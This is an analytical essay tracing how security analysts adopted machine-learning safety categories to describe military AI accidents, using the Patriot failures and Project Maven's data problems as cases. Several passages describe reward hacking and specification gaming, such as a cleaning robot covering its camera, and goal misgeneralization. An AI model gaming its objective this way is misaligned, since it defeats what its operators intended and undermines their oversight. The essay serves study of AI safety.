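# How security analysts turned machine-learning safety failures into "AI accidents"

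## The failure categories and the military idea of an accident

Machine-learning safety is a branch of computer science that studies unintended harm from systems trained on data. Its researchers commonly sort failures into three categories. Specification means telling a system what it should do, usually through a mathematical objective. Robustness is whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual, degraded or hostile. Assurance is the ability to understand, monitor and correct a system in use. From about 2019, analysts at national-security think tanks borrowed these categories to describe accidents with military AI. They used "AI accident" to mean unintended harm from an AI system, as distinct from deliberate misuse.

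Armed forces had a vocabulary for machines that kill the wrong people long before safety researchers described their categories of machine-learning failure. Military engineers wrote of reliability, requirements and mishaps, and had procedures for dealing with each. Those terms could describe most of the researchers' categories. Two that fitted badly were specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way the designers did not want, and emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from training or from interactions between systems. It is hard to judge whether analysts kept these as separate problems or came to treat them as ordinary reliability problems without knowing what each group originally meant by its terms.

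### Models, objectives and rewards

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a person wrote. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that the methods of software safety engineering assume people have explicitly programmed the system's control structure. An engineer who wants to know why such a program did something can follow the rules back to the line responsible.

Machine learning works differently. To build a spam filter, programmers choose a general-purpose formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect a large set of messages that people have already labelled as spam or ordinary email. A training procedure runs a message through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this millions of times. The formula with its final numbers is the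 trained model. It contains no written rule about lotteries or miracle cures, although its parameters may together have the effect of one. The largest models now have trillions of parameters, and engineers cannot predict what such a model will do by inspecting its code. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, traces military worries about these models to this difficulty.

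Training uses an objective function to measure how well the model is doing. If θ stands for all the parameters and J(θ) for their score, training is a search for the θ with the highest J(θ). The designers' other wishes affect the search only if they are built into the score, the data or the training method.

In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, takes actions in an environment, and a reward function turns the results into a number, such as points in a video game or one point for each parcel a warehouse robot delivers. Training makes actions that led to high total reward more frequent. Developers of large language models have relied heavily on this method since late 2024, rewarding a model when it solves a mathematics problem or completes a coding task. The reward always stands in for what someone actually wants, such as a clean warehouse or a working program, so they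 have to find a number that goes up when they get it.

### Where a design goes wrong

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the field its most widely used account of how machine-learning systems can fail. The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that discussing AI accidents in terms of superintelligent agents led to speculation, and they wanted to focus on practical problems with existing methods. They described an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They mentioned military uses of autonomous systems once, in a list of concerns, such as privacy and fairness, that they supported others in studying.

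Amodei and colleagues classify failures by where in the design process things went wrong, and they illustrate the categories with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The designer may have written the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning might knock over a vase because that is quicker, which they call a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might switch off its own vision, which they call reward hacking. Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones, but nobody has time to decide about every object. Finally, the objective may be correct but the learning may go badly, as when the robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

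Wrong-objective cases differ from the others in that more data and better training do not solve the problem. According to Amodei and colleagues, maximising a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Training brings the model closer to the objective the designer wrote down, and that objective is wrong.

The designer could revise the specification, but each revision is itself a specification that can be wrong. Amodei and colleagues work through several attempts for the vase. Penalising the robot for breaking the vase protects only the vase, and an office contains many other things one might break. A general penalty on change, which subtracts from the reward the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present and initial states, seems more promising. But an agent trained this way would also resist changes made by other people. The designer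 could instead compare the room with how it would have been had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" is awkward to define if the robot is carrying a heavy box at the time. Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, using an information-theoretic measure of how many distinct outcomes it can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as one bit, because it is either pressed or not.

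Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes, in response to an objection they raised themselves, that individual designers are merely incompetent and should choose better objectives. A robot perceives only part of a room, so its reward has to rest on an imperfect measure. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may also stop tracking it once a system is rewarded for increasing it. Using more bleach usually goes with more cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Their real examples in 2016 were modest, including game-playing agents that exploited glitches to win and an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby computer. They also conceded that in simple systems designers can often catch such faults in testing without much harm. They based their argument that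 reward hacking is a deep problem on its appearance in many unrelated fields and on their expectation that it would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

Later writers have found the scheme useful but incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases and examines what the definitions leave out. But writers still follow the scheme's basic method of asking at what stage of building the system an accident began.

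### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the three-way division that the think tanks later adopted. It is simpler than the 2016 list and easier to explain to people who don't train models.

An advertising system can illustrate a specification problem. Its owners want to learn which advertisements people find useful, and they use clicks as the measure. The system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which attracts more clicks, so an advertisement that happens to do well one afternoon stays on top permanently. Clicks no longer measure usefulness, even though nothing in the system has broken.

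A car's camera system has a robustness failure if it reads speed signs correctly in the sunny photographs used for training but misreads them in snow. Researchers call a systematic difference between training data and the data a system encounters in use distributional shift. Distributional shift and inputs that an opponent has designed to cause errors are the standard robustness problems.

Assurance concerns whether people can understand, monitor and control a system. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank patients by urgency. If doctors cannot find out the basis for a ranking, cannot tell when the rankings have got worse, and cannot overrule them, the hospital has an assurance problem even when every ranking is right. CSET, the Georgetown think tank whose reports later brought these categories into security analysis, describes assurance in terms of whether human operators can easily analyse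 and understand a system. Safety engineers had long used "assurance" differently, to mean justified confidence that a system is safe.

The DeepMind team also distinguished three meanings of "specification", which are more useful than the headings. The ideal specification is what the designers wish for. The design specification is what they use to build the system. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system does. For the cleaning robot, the ideal might be an office that is clean and otherwise undisturbed, and the design might be one point for every minute the camera registers no mess. If the trained robot spends its days with the camera covered, the revealed specification is something like "keep the camera dark".

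In that example the system behaves as designed, but the design doesn't match what people wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines misspecification as this gap between ideal and design, and counts the environment and training algorithm as part of the design, along with the reward. The other gap, between design and revealed specification, can open even when the design is sound. For example, a robot correctly rewarded for emptying bins may learn to go to doors if every bin in its training office stood beside one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses its title as the name for this second gap, in which the system learns the wrong goal from a correct objective because nothing in training distinguished the two.

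That paper also treats goal misgeneralization as one part of the broader robustness problem, in which it includes any poor behaviour, even random behaviour. So a robot that stalls in unfamiliar rooms and a robot that competently pursues the wrong goal in them can both be classed as robustness failures. The label is defensible in each case, but it doesn't distinguish a machine that stops working from one that works well at something else, and that difference matters when the machine is armed.

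### What defence engineers meant by reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function for a given time under stated conditions. Adams's short NASA tutorial, *Reliability*, treats a reliability statement as incomplete if it omits the probability, function, time or conditions. For example, if a radar's faults occur at a constant average rate of one every 500 hours, the chance that it runs for a day without one is e^(−24/500), or about 95 per cent.

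Measuring reliability requires first defining what counts as a failure. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, requires explicit definitions of both the function and the failure. NAVSEA, the US Navy command that buys and maintains ships and their weapons, makes the same demand, since it equates performance with satisfactory operation against clearly specified criteria. All of these definitions take the required function as given, so they can be used to measure how often a system falls short of it but not to judge whether it was the right function.

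Defence engineers knew that a specification could be wrong. *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists ill-defined and changing requirements as a recurring problem in military software. But engineers treated this as a management and procurement problem, like late delivery and cost overruns. People also interpret a requirements document as they turn it into a program. A contractor who reads "keep the office free of visible mess" will not propose covering the camera, but a machine-learning system might, because it optimises its objective function as written.

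"Accident" had a separate history in defence safety work, where the usual word is now "mishap", meaning an event or series of events that ends in unintentional death, injury or damage. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) replaced an instruction from 2000 that had "accident" in its title. It sorts mishaps by setting, such as aviation, weapons, ground or afloat, and has officials assign each one a class. Friendly fire has its own rules, with safety and legal investigations. The scheme is used to count losses and learn from them, and it does not consider what a designer intended. Amodei and colleagues start with the designer's intention and ask at which step the system departed from that intention.

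### Dhahran, 1991

Defence writers most readily cite a case involving the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the area never fired at the missile.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the system's clock. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the range gate, a small region of sky in which to look next. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, but the calculation needed a number with a fractional part. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one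 third has no exact decimal form, and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick.

That loss would not matter over an hour or two, but it grew with the count, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours, or more than 3.6 million ticks. The error in the range gate's position is roughly the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, which is about 2,000 metres per second in GAO's figures.

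| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target fell outside the gate. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error to zero.

The Army had most of this information. On 11 February it received Israeli data that revealed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and did not work out when the system would stop tracking. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

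The arithmetic error was clearly a reliability failure. Everyone agreed on what the Patriot should do, the program calculated the wrong part of the sky to search, and a correction to the program fixed it. The "stated conditions" complicate this classification somewhat. Designers had built the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. The Army was using it against missiles flying at around five times the speed of sound, from fixed positions, for days at a time. A safety researcher could reasonably classify that mismatch as a robustness failure.

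### The shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's record. The Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. In a summary that also covers the three deaths, the board concluded that the battalions had "operated reliably".

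Accounts of the Tornado shootdown emphasize different causes. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report carried US Central Command's finding that the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was faulty, and that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement when it fired. The Defense Science Board blamed the identification system more generally, saying that it had performed very poorly and that training exercises had already exposed the weakness. The board added that, with 41,000 allied flights and some 60 Patriot units, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a one-in-a-million error would probably cause an incident or two.

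Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts the events in *Patriot Wars*. The system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby so that the Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that units should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Close to its supposed target, the interceptor switched to its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

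An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought it unwarranted, since in both incidents the crews had trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. He considers the automatic mode a more important cause. Its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant for the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when almost anything overhead would be hostile and the tolerance for error was very high. Over Iraq in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

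*Off Target* cites Dhahran and the 2003 shootdowns as examples of unreliability and treats misalignment, meaning a system's pursuit of something other than what its designers or operators intended, as a separate category. That seems right for Dhahran but only partly right for 2003. Mistaking a Tornado for a missile is an error, and so is a false track. But automatic mode was meant to fire on whatever the software classified as a ballistic missile unless a human stepped in. The Defense Science Board called the operating philosophy a poor match for the conditions and recommended a protocol that gave operators more control, along with better identification equipment. Nobody had trained the Patriot on data or given it a reward, so this is not specification gaming, but a good share of the fault lay in what the Army had set the system to do.

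### Departing from a specification and fulfilling it

In a reliability failure, the system does not perform its specified function, and engineers can in principle find the discrepancy by comparing its behaviour with the specification. A specification failure can happen even when the system meets its specification exactly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that an accident need not involve any malfunction, and provides useful notation. Let Π be the set of all policies (rules for choosing actions) that a system could follow, and let Π_H be the set of policies that people would find acceptable. If the policy that scores highest on the stated objective lies outside Π_H, a system that optimises the objective perfectly will behave unacceptably.

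The distinction determines which tests are worth running. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopts an order of work from safety engineering in which developers specify the properties they want, validate that those properties are desirable, design and implement the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Verification can catch a drifting clock but not the robot with the covered camera, which gets a perfect score on the measure its designers chose, however long the test runs. To find that failure, someone has to check the office itself.

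## How the categories entered security analysis

Analysts who wrote about military robots had a definition of failure before they had the three categories. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS paper, Scharre (2016) defined the failure of an autonomous system as a loss of effective control, in which the system "no longer is behaving in accordance with human operator intention". The paper came out in February 2016, four months before Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he did not take the definition from them. He more likely took it from the Pentagon, where he had led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. That policy aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target.

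### An accident theory without machine learning

Scharre's definition includes the Patriot's drifting clock and, with some stretching, the cleaning robot that covers its camera, because nobody in the office wanted the robot to do that. The words "no longer" fit the robot less well because they suggest a system that behaved properly until something happened to it. His list of causes gives the same impression. It includes software bugs, unforeseen interactions between components or with the environment, systems too opaque for their operators to understand, and hacking, but not a wrong objective. He came close to that idea in his introduction, writing that an autonomous system does exactly what its programmers told it to do, which is useful or maddening depending on whether they told it the right thing. But he treated this as brittleness, a lack of common sense outside the expected conditions,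 and his main remedy was a person who could step in.

Scharre measured the danger of a system by its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person could correct it. Three anti-radar weapons could share the same fault, mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones, and still differ in damage potential. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen, so it has little chance of finding a wrong target. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours looking for any enemy radar, so it is much more likely to find a friendly one, though it can hit only one target. A reusable drone that chose its own targets could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. Amodei and colleagues would ask at which step of the design the fault arose, whereas Scharre asked how much damage it could do before somebody stopped it, which can be answered without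 a theory of how machine learning fails.

Scharre took most of his theory of accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled" will inevitably have accidents over a long enough period. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes others and leaves people little time to react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal, a closed valve and a stuck valve combined within 13 seconds, and the operators did not discover the stuck valve for two hours and 20 minutes. Scharre thanked three readers, including Hawley, the Patriot specialist, and John Borrie of the UN's disarmament research institute.

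Scharre discussed machine learning only in a short passage on a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. They found that image classifiers could mistake patterns resembling static or wavy lines for animals, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Scharre accepted that any classifier makes some mistakes, but he worried that these were so unlike human ones that an operator could not predict them.

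### Great powers and their accidents

Imbrie and Kania (2019) applied this theory to relations between states in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a CSET brief. They warned that military powers might rush to deploy unsafe or untested systems, and listed the chief risks as "failures, accidents, or unexpected emergent behaviors". Their only citation for that sentence was Scharre's "Killer Apps", a *Foreign Affairs* article. They cited Hawley on the Patriot for the dangers of human-machine interaction. Their introduction cites machine-learning papers, but to support a point about deliberate attacks. CSET's 2019 account of AI accidents therefore relied on CNAS, and it treated emergent behaviour as a category on a par with failure in general.

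Scharre had noted in 2016 that emergent behaviour could come from an individual system or from a swarm of simple ones coordinating their actions. Imbrie and Kania did not specify which they meant, although they separately warned that interactions among deployed AI systems could make inadvertent escalation more likely. They described the diplomatic difficulty more precisely. Helping rivals make military AI safer would reduce the chance of an accident that harmed both them and the United States, but it might also let those rivals field reliable weapons sooner.

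In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, January 2021), Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five sources for the statement that deep learning is a "relatively immature technology with significant vulnerabilities and reliability concerns". The citation is fair, since part of the paper is about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. But the statement does not convey the paper's more unusual argument, that a wrong objective produces harm even with perfect learning. A reader of the statement might reasonably expect such problems to go away as the technology matured.

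Elsewhere in the paper, Horowitz and Scharre described something like a specification problem without using the term. They wrote that an autonomous system may follow its programming without malfunctioning and still do something that a commander would not have wanted a person in the same position to do. They presented this as a matter of military command. For accidents in general, they recommended measures centred on test and evaluation, the formal process a military uses to check a system before and after fielding it. States could publicly commit to thorough testing, be more open about their testing procedures, agree on international standards and share civilian safety research.

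They cite Imbrie and Kania in their notes and thank Helen Toner of CSET in their acknowledgements for reviewing the report. Toner then co-wrote the publications that brought DeepMind's categories to policymakers.

### From research topics to kinds of accident

The categories entered security analysis through CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of short briefs for policymakers that Toner began with Tim Rudner in 2021. That July, Arnold and Toner (2021) used the same categories in *AI Accidents*, another CSET brief, to explain how accidents happen. They credit the three-part framework to Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team, and thank Maini for feedback on the brief.

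Ortega and Maini had proposed the framework for a narrower purpose, to organise research. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* reproduces the passage, written for the blog's launch, in which they called it "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research". Arnold and Toner used it to sort things that might go wrong in a power station or a war. One accident may involve several research problems at once, so the categories were bound to fit accidents less neatly than they fitted research topics.

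The wording also changed. The table's first two columns describe what a system should be like, and the last describes what happens when it fails.

| Category | DeepMind, 2018 | CSET's overview, 2021 | Arnold and Toner, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Behaviour matches the operator's true intentions | Behaviour matches the system designer's intentions | The system pursues something subtly different from what the designer or operator intended |
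| Robustness | The system stays within safe limits when something disturbs it | The system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings | Abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction |
| Assurance | People can understand and control the system in operation | Operators can easily analyse and understand the system | People cannot adequately monitor or control the system in operation |

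In the specification row, CSET replaced the operator with the designer, and Arnold and Toner then included both. The difference is slight for an office robot, but a weapon's designer usually works for a contractor, while its operator is a soldier who may use it years later for a purpose the contractor never considered. Analysts could have kept the operator, as Wang and Englander did with the phrase "the operator's true intentions" in *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, an undated report from Johns Hopkins University.

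Arnold and Toner also left out DeepMind's distinction between ideal, design and revealed specifications. Their short definition of specification problems is broad enough to include goal misgeneralization, but their fuller explanation is narrower, because it traces these problems to rules that do not capture everything people want. A policymaker who read the brief would learn that designers can write a bad objective, but not that a system trained on a good objective can still learn the wrong goal.

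CSET's overview kept DeepMind's phrase about safe limits for robustness. Arnold and Toner wrote about malfunction instead, and explained that robustness is "the same basic concept" that reliability engineers have long applied to nuclear and chemical plants, although AI brings new difficulties such as distributional shift. They therefore merged robustness with reliability deliberately. This approach suits a system that stops working in bad weather better than one that competently pursues the wrong goal in those conditions.

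### Assurance loses control and gets it back

Assurance changed the most, first narrowing and then widening. DeepMind's version covered both understanding a system and controlling it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), which summarises the framework, gives as examples whether people can interpret an agent's policy and whether they can easily and safely turn it off. CSET's overview dropped control, partly because Rudner and Toner confined the series to technical research and set aside questions such as how to train operators. The brief on assurance therefore covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Arnold and Toner then restored monitoring and control to the category, and added bad interfaces and operators who trust a machine too much.

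The narrow version spread to aerospace engineering. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) takes its categories from CSET and treats assurance as analogous to interpretability. It defines robustness as the ability to behave reliably across a wide range of decisions. It also judges the three categories insufficient for human-machine teams, which is understandable given what the narrow version leaves out of assurance.

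CSET narrowed the categories further when it counted research papers. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched a large database of scientific literature for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning, a family of methods in which a system learns its objective from people, is one remedy for specification problems, and it replaced them as a category. The search found eight groups of papers, 15,197 in total. One group of 4,406, almost all on inputs designed to fool a model, was larger than the three reward-learning groups combined, which had about 4,000. The counts are a poor measure of how researchers divide their time. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because the whole field uses it, and they warned that their categories were not exhaustive.

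Specification got its own brief in December 2021, five months after *AI Accidents* and after the series had covered robustness and interpretability. CSET's brief defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what its designers would like it to do, and compares the problem to a genie who grants wishes literally. It also draws on the economists' principal-agent problem, in which one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ. These comparisons distinguish the problem from a breakdown, since the genie works perfectly. But the brief then sets the goal of making systems "robust to potential errors or inaccuracies in the specification", which describes the remedy for specification problems in terms of robustness, a separate category.

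Think tanks are not responsible for all of this drift, because researchers' own usage has changed too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assurance as the broad process of determining whether a system performs as expected, which is closer to the safety engineers' sense than to DeepMind's. It also reports that much research now treats alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. This is close to Scharre's 2016 definition.

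### Twelve invented accidents

Arnold and Toner illustrate the categories with twelve fictional accidents, six under robustness, three under specification and three under assurance. Only two are military, one about missile defence and one about a targeting system, and both are robustness failures, in which the machine misreads its inputs. A defence official who read only those two would see no example of a weapon that achieved the wrong objective, or of one that its crew could not stop.

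Both military cases fall under robustness, which is weak evidence that Arnold and Toner found it the most natural way to think about military accidents. They wrote for policymakers in general, and the other ten of their twelve cases are civilian. Six of the twelve cases fall under robustness, so two picked at random would both do so with probability (6/12) × (5/11), or about 23 per cent.

The availability of real cases may matter more. The endnotes identify the sources for most of the stories. The missile-defence story draws on the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The targeting story draws on experiments that fooled image classifiers. For specification, the sources were navigation apps that sent drivers towards wildfires, a program that played *Super Mario Bros.* and a cyberattack on a German steel mill. The brief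 cites no case of a military system gaming its objective.

The brief did keep specification as a separate category. Two of its stories concern the same power company's software, which first fails because of bad data and, after the company fixes that, fails again because its objective ignores wear on the turbines. Together, the stories illustrate that better input checks alone are not enough.

Only one of Arnold and Toner's three specification stories, about a chip factory, shows specification gaming in the strict sense, where a system meets its stated goal in a perverse way. In the other two, the objective omits something important. Arnold and Toner hope that testing will catch most such behaviour, but expect that as systems become common "even the rarest potential malfunctions are bound to occur". This argument depends on how widely the systems are used, and would apply equally to a mechanical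 part such as a valve. Amodei and colleagues had instead based their forecast on growing complexity.

### Where the risk factors came from

The brief then turns to the circumstances that make serious accidents more likely, and lists five. Its endnotes show where each came from.

| Risk factor | Support in the brief | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Scharre's "Killer Apps"; press reports on the Boeing 737 MAX | Security analysis and aviation accidents |
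| System complexity | Perrow's *Normal Accidents* | Accident research |
| Speed beyond human intervention | Scharre's "A Million Mistakes a Second" | Security analysis |
| Untrained or distracted users | An essay on why people are poor monitors of computers | Human factors |
| Many copies of one system | No source; a comparison with attacks on Microsoft Windows | Cybersecurity |

Perrow's complexity and the distracted user come from the study of accidents with older technology. Competition and speed come through Scharre, although Arnold and Toner support competition with the example of the 737 MAX, which they note does not use machine learning. None of the five is based on a machine-learning paper.

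The last factor comes closest, since it concerns a single trained model running in many places, such as every car in a fleet. But Scharre had made the same point about weapons in 2016, arguing that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of that type, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. His argument applies to any weapons that run identical software, whether or not that software was produced by machine learning.

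All five conditions would make any category of failure more likely or more harmful, which makes them useful to an official who has to decide where to be careful. This part of the brief therefore doesn't depend on the distinction between a system that breaks and one that pursues the wrong thing. The list omits how hard an objective is to write down and how strongly a system optimises it, which a researcher worried about specification would ask about first.

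The recommendations are similarly mixed. Arnold and Toner propose a shared record of accidents and near misses, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database, and a national testbed to check systems for safety and reliability. Both would suit an ordinary unreliable machine. Arnold and Toner also name robustness, specification and assurance as research areas that need federal money. They thus treat specification as a subject for government-funded research, while their practical advice for people running systems comes mostly from older industries.

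### Four dimensions instead of three categories

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), one of the main CNAS reports on the subject, no longer used the three-part division. The report, by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, is a primer on how AI might contribute to catastrophes. It sorts 22 issues into four dimensions of safety: new capabilities, technical safety challenges, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions under which companies and states develop it.

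Specification gaming is listed by name, alongside alignment, first among the six technical challenges. Robustness, adversarial attacks and interpretability are now separate entries below it. Drexel and Withers introduce the group by asking how "technical failures" can escalate risks, so they treat specification gaming as a technical fault like the others. Assurance is no longer a heading. Understanding a model and losing control of it remain among the technical challenges, but most of the material on operators has moved to the dimension on complex systems. There it joins older ideas from the study of automation, such as the "lumberjack effect", in which the more people depend on a machine, the worse they cope when it fails.

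The primer also puts emergent behaviour in its dimension on complex systems, directly after tight coupling, the term Scharre had taken from Perrow. It lists "emergent capabilities" separately, under new capabilities. This is clearer than Imbrie and Kania's usage because it separates a model's unexpected abilities from unexpected events in the larger system around it. The primer also puts specification gaming and emergent behaviour in different dimensions, although Drexel and Withers caution that the issues are most likely to lead to catastrophe in combination. CNAS did not publish a paper specifically on misalignment until *Off Target*, two years later.

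## Unfamiliar conditions and scarce battlefield data

Arnold and Toner told policymakers that robustness was an old idea from reliability engineering, and gave distributional shift as an example of a difficulty that machine learning had added to it. This difficulty follows directly from the mathematics of training.

### An average over the wrong places

A recognition model learns from n examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ, such as an image, with a correct answer yᵢ, such as "tank". A loss function ℓ turns each mistake into a number, and training searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

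(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer for the i-th image. Minimising this average is the same as maximising the score J(θ) from the first section, with the sign reversed. Developers then check the model on examples held back from training, usually from the same collection. This check estimates the average error under P, the distribution of that collection, but a soldier who relies on the model cares about the average error under Q, the distribution of the inputs the model receives in use.

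Suppose 98 of every 100 training images come from a desert and two come from snow. A model that recognises every vehicle in the desert and none in the snow scores 98 per cent on a test set with the same mix. On a winter front where 90 of every 100 images contain snow, the same model scores 10 per cent. If the training set had no snow, training would not directly correct the model's errors on snow images. The model might still do well on them, since a tank in snow looks much like a tank in sand, but its test score would be little help in predicting that.

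*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways in which Q can differ from P. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as with snow. In a label shift, the mix of answers changes, perhaps because a new type of vehicle has arrived. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change. If an army captures enemy trucks and drives them, the enemy's software faces a concept shift, because the trucks look the same but are now hostile.

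A model can also get a high average score in a way nobody intended. Synthetic aperture radar builds images of the ground from radar echoes. For more than 25 years researchers have tested software that recognises objects in these images on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and deep networks now score about 99 per cent. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle stands, and trained a network on the remaining frame of ground, 16 pixels wide. The network still named the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Radar specialists had warned about this effect since 2004, but MSTAR remained the standard test.

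Shaya then turned to a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of scene. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8 per cent on held-back images of those scenes and 22.8 per cent on images from a factory, a city and a wood. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background that had helped the network in training was lowering its accuracy in the new scenes. Most of the loss remained. Part of that may still come from the background, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle only about 45, but some must come from differences in how the vehicles themselves look on radar in different surroundings.

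### Why armed forces are short of data

An army cannot collect data on enemy attacks the way a self-driving car company can collect more miles in the rain. In their CNAS paper on international stability, Horowitz and Scharre point out that large data sets may not exist for early warning of rare events, such as a nuclear attack, or for tracking an adversary's behaviour on the battlefield. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so a model built to recognise such an attack has to learn from test launches and simulations. A fully realistic test would need the enemy's real missiles and decoys, the weather on the day of the attack, and a government that believed war had started.

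Secrecy and cost limit the data even for common objects. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection of 40 civilian vehicles, lists data sensitivity, the cost of gathering radar images and the difficulty of labelling them as obstacles to large open datasets. More than half of the studies of radar target recognition in the preceding five years still relied on MSTAR, a dataset from the 1990s.

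A military may own data that it cannot use to train a model. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that the team gained access to several years of footage but found it was too old to integrate with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some scrawled expletives on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

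Conditions also change during data collection. Armies repaint vehicles, add armour and abandon tactics that have stopped working. An enemy that understands the software may also design inputs to defeat it. Horowitz and Scharre add that the temptation to cut testing short has historically been strongest just before and during wars, when old data is also likely to be least representative.

### Maven leaves the desert

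Maven's algorithms learned largely from footage of the Middle East. By Manson's account, they eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in the snow, and they could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. The team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but that took time, and an army most needs the software to work in the opening days of a war.

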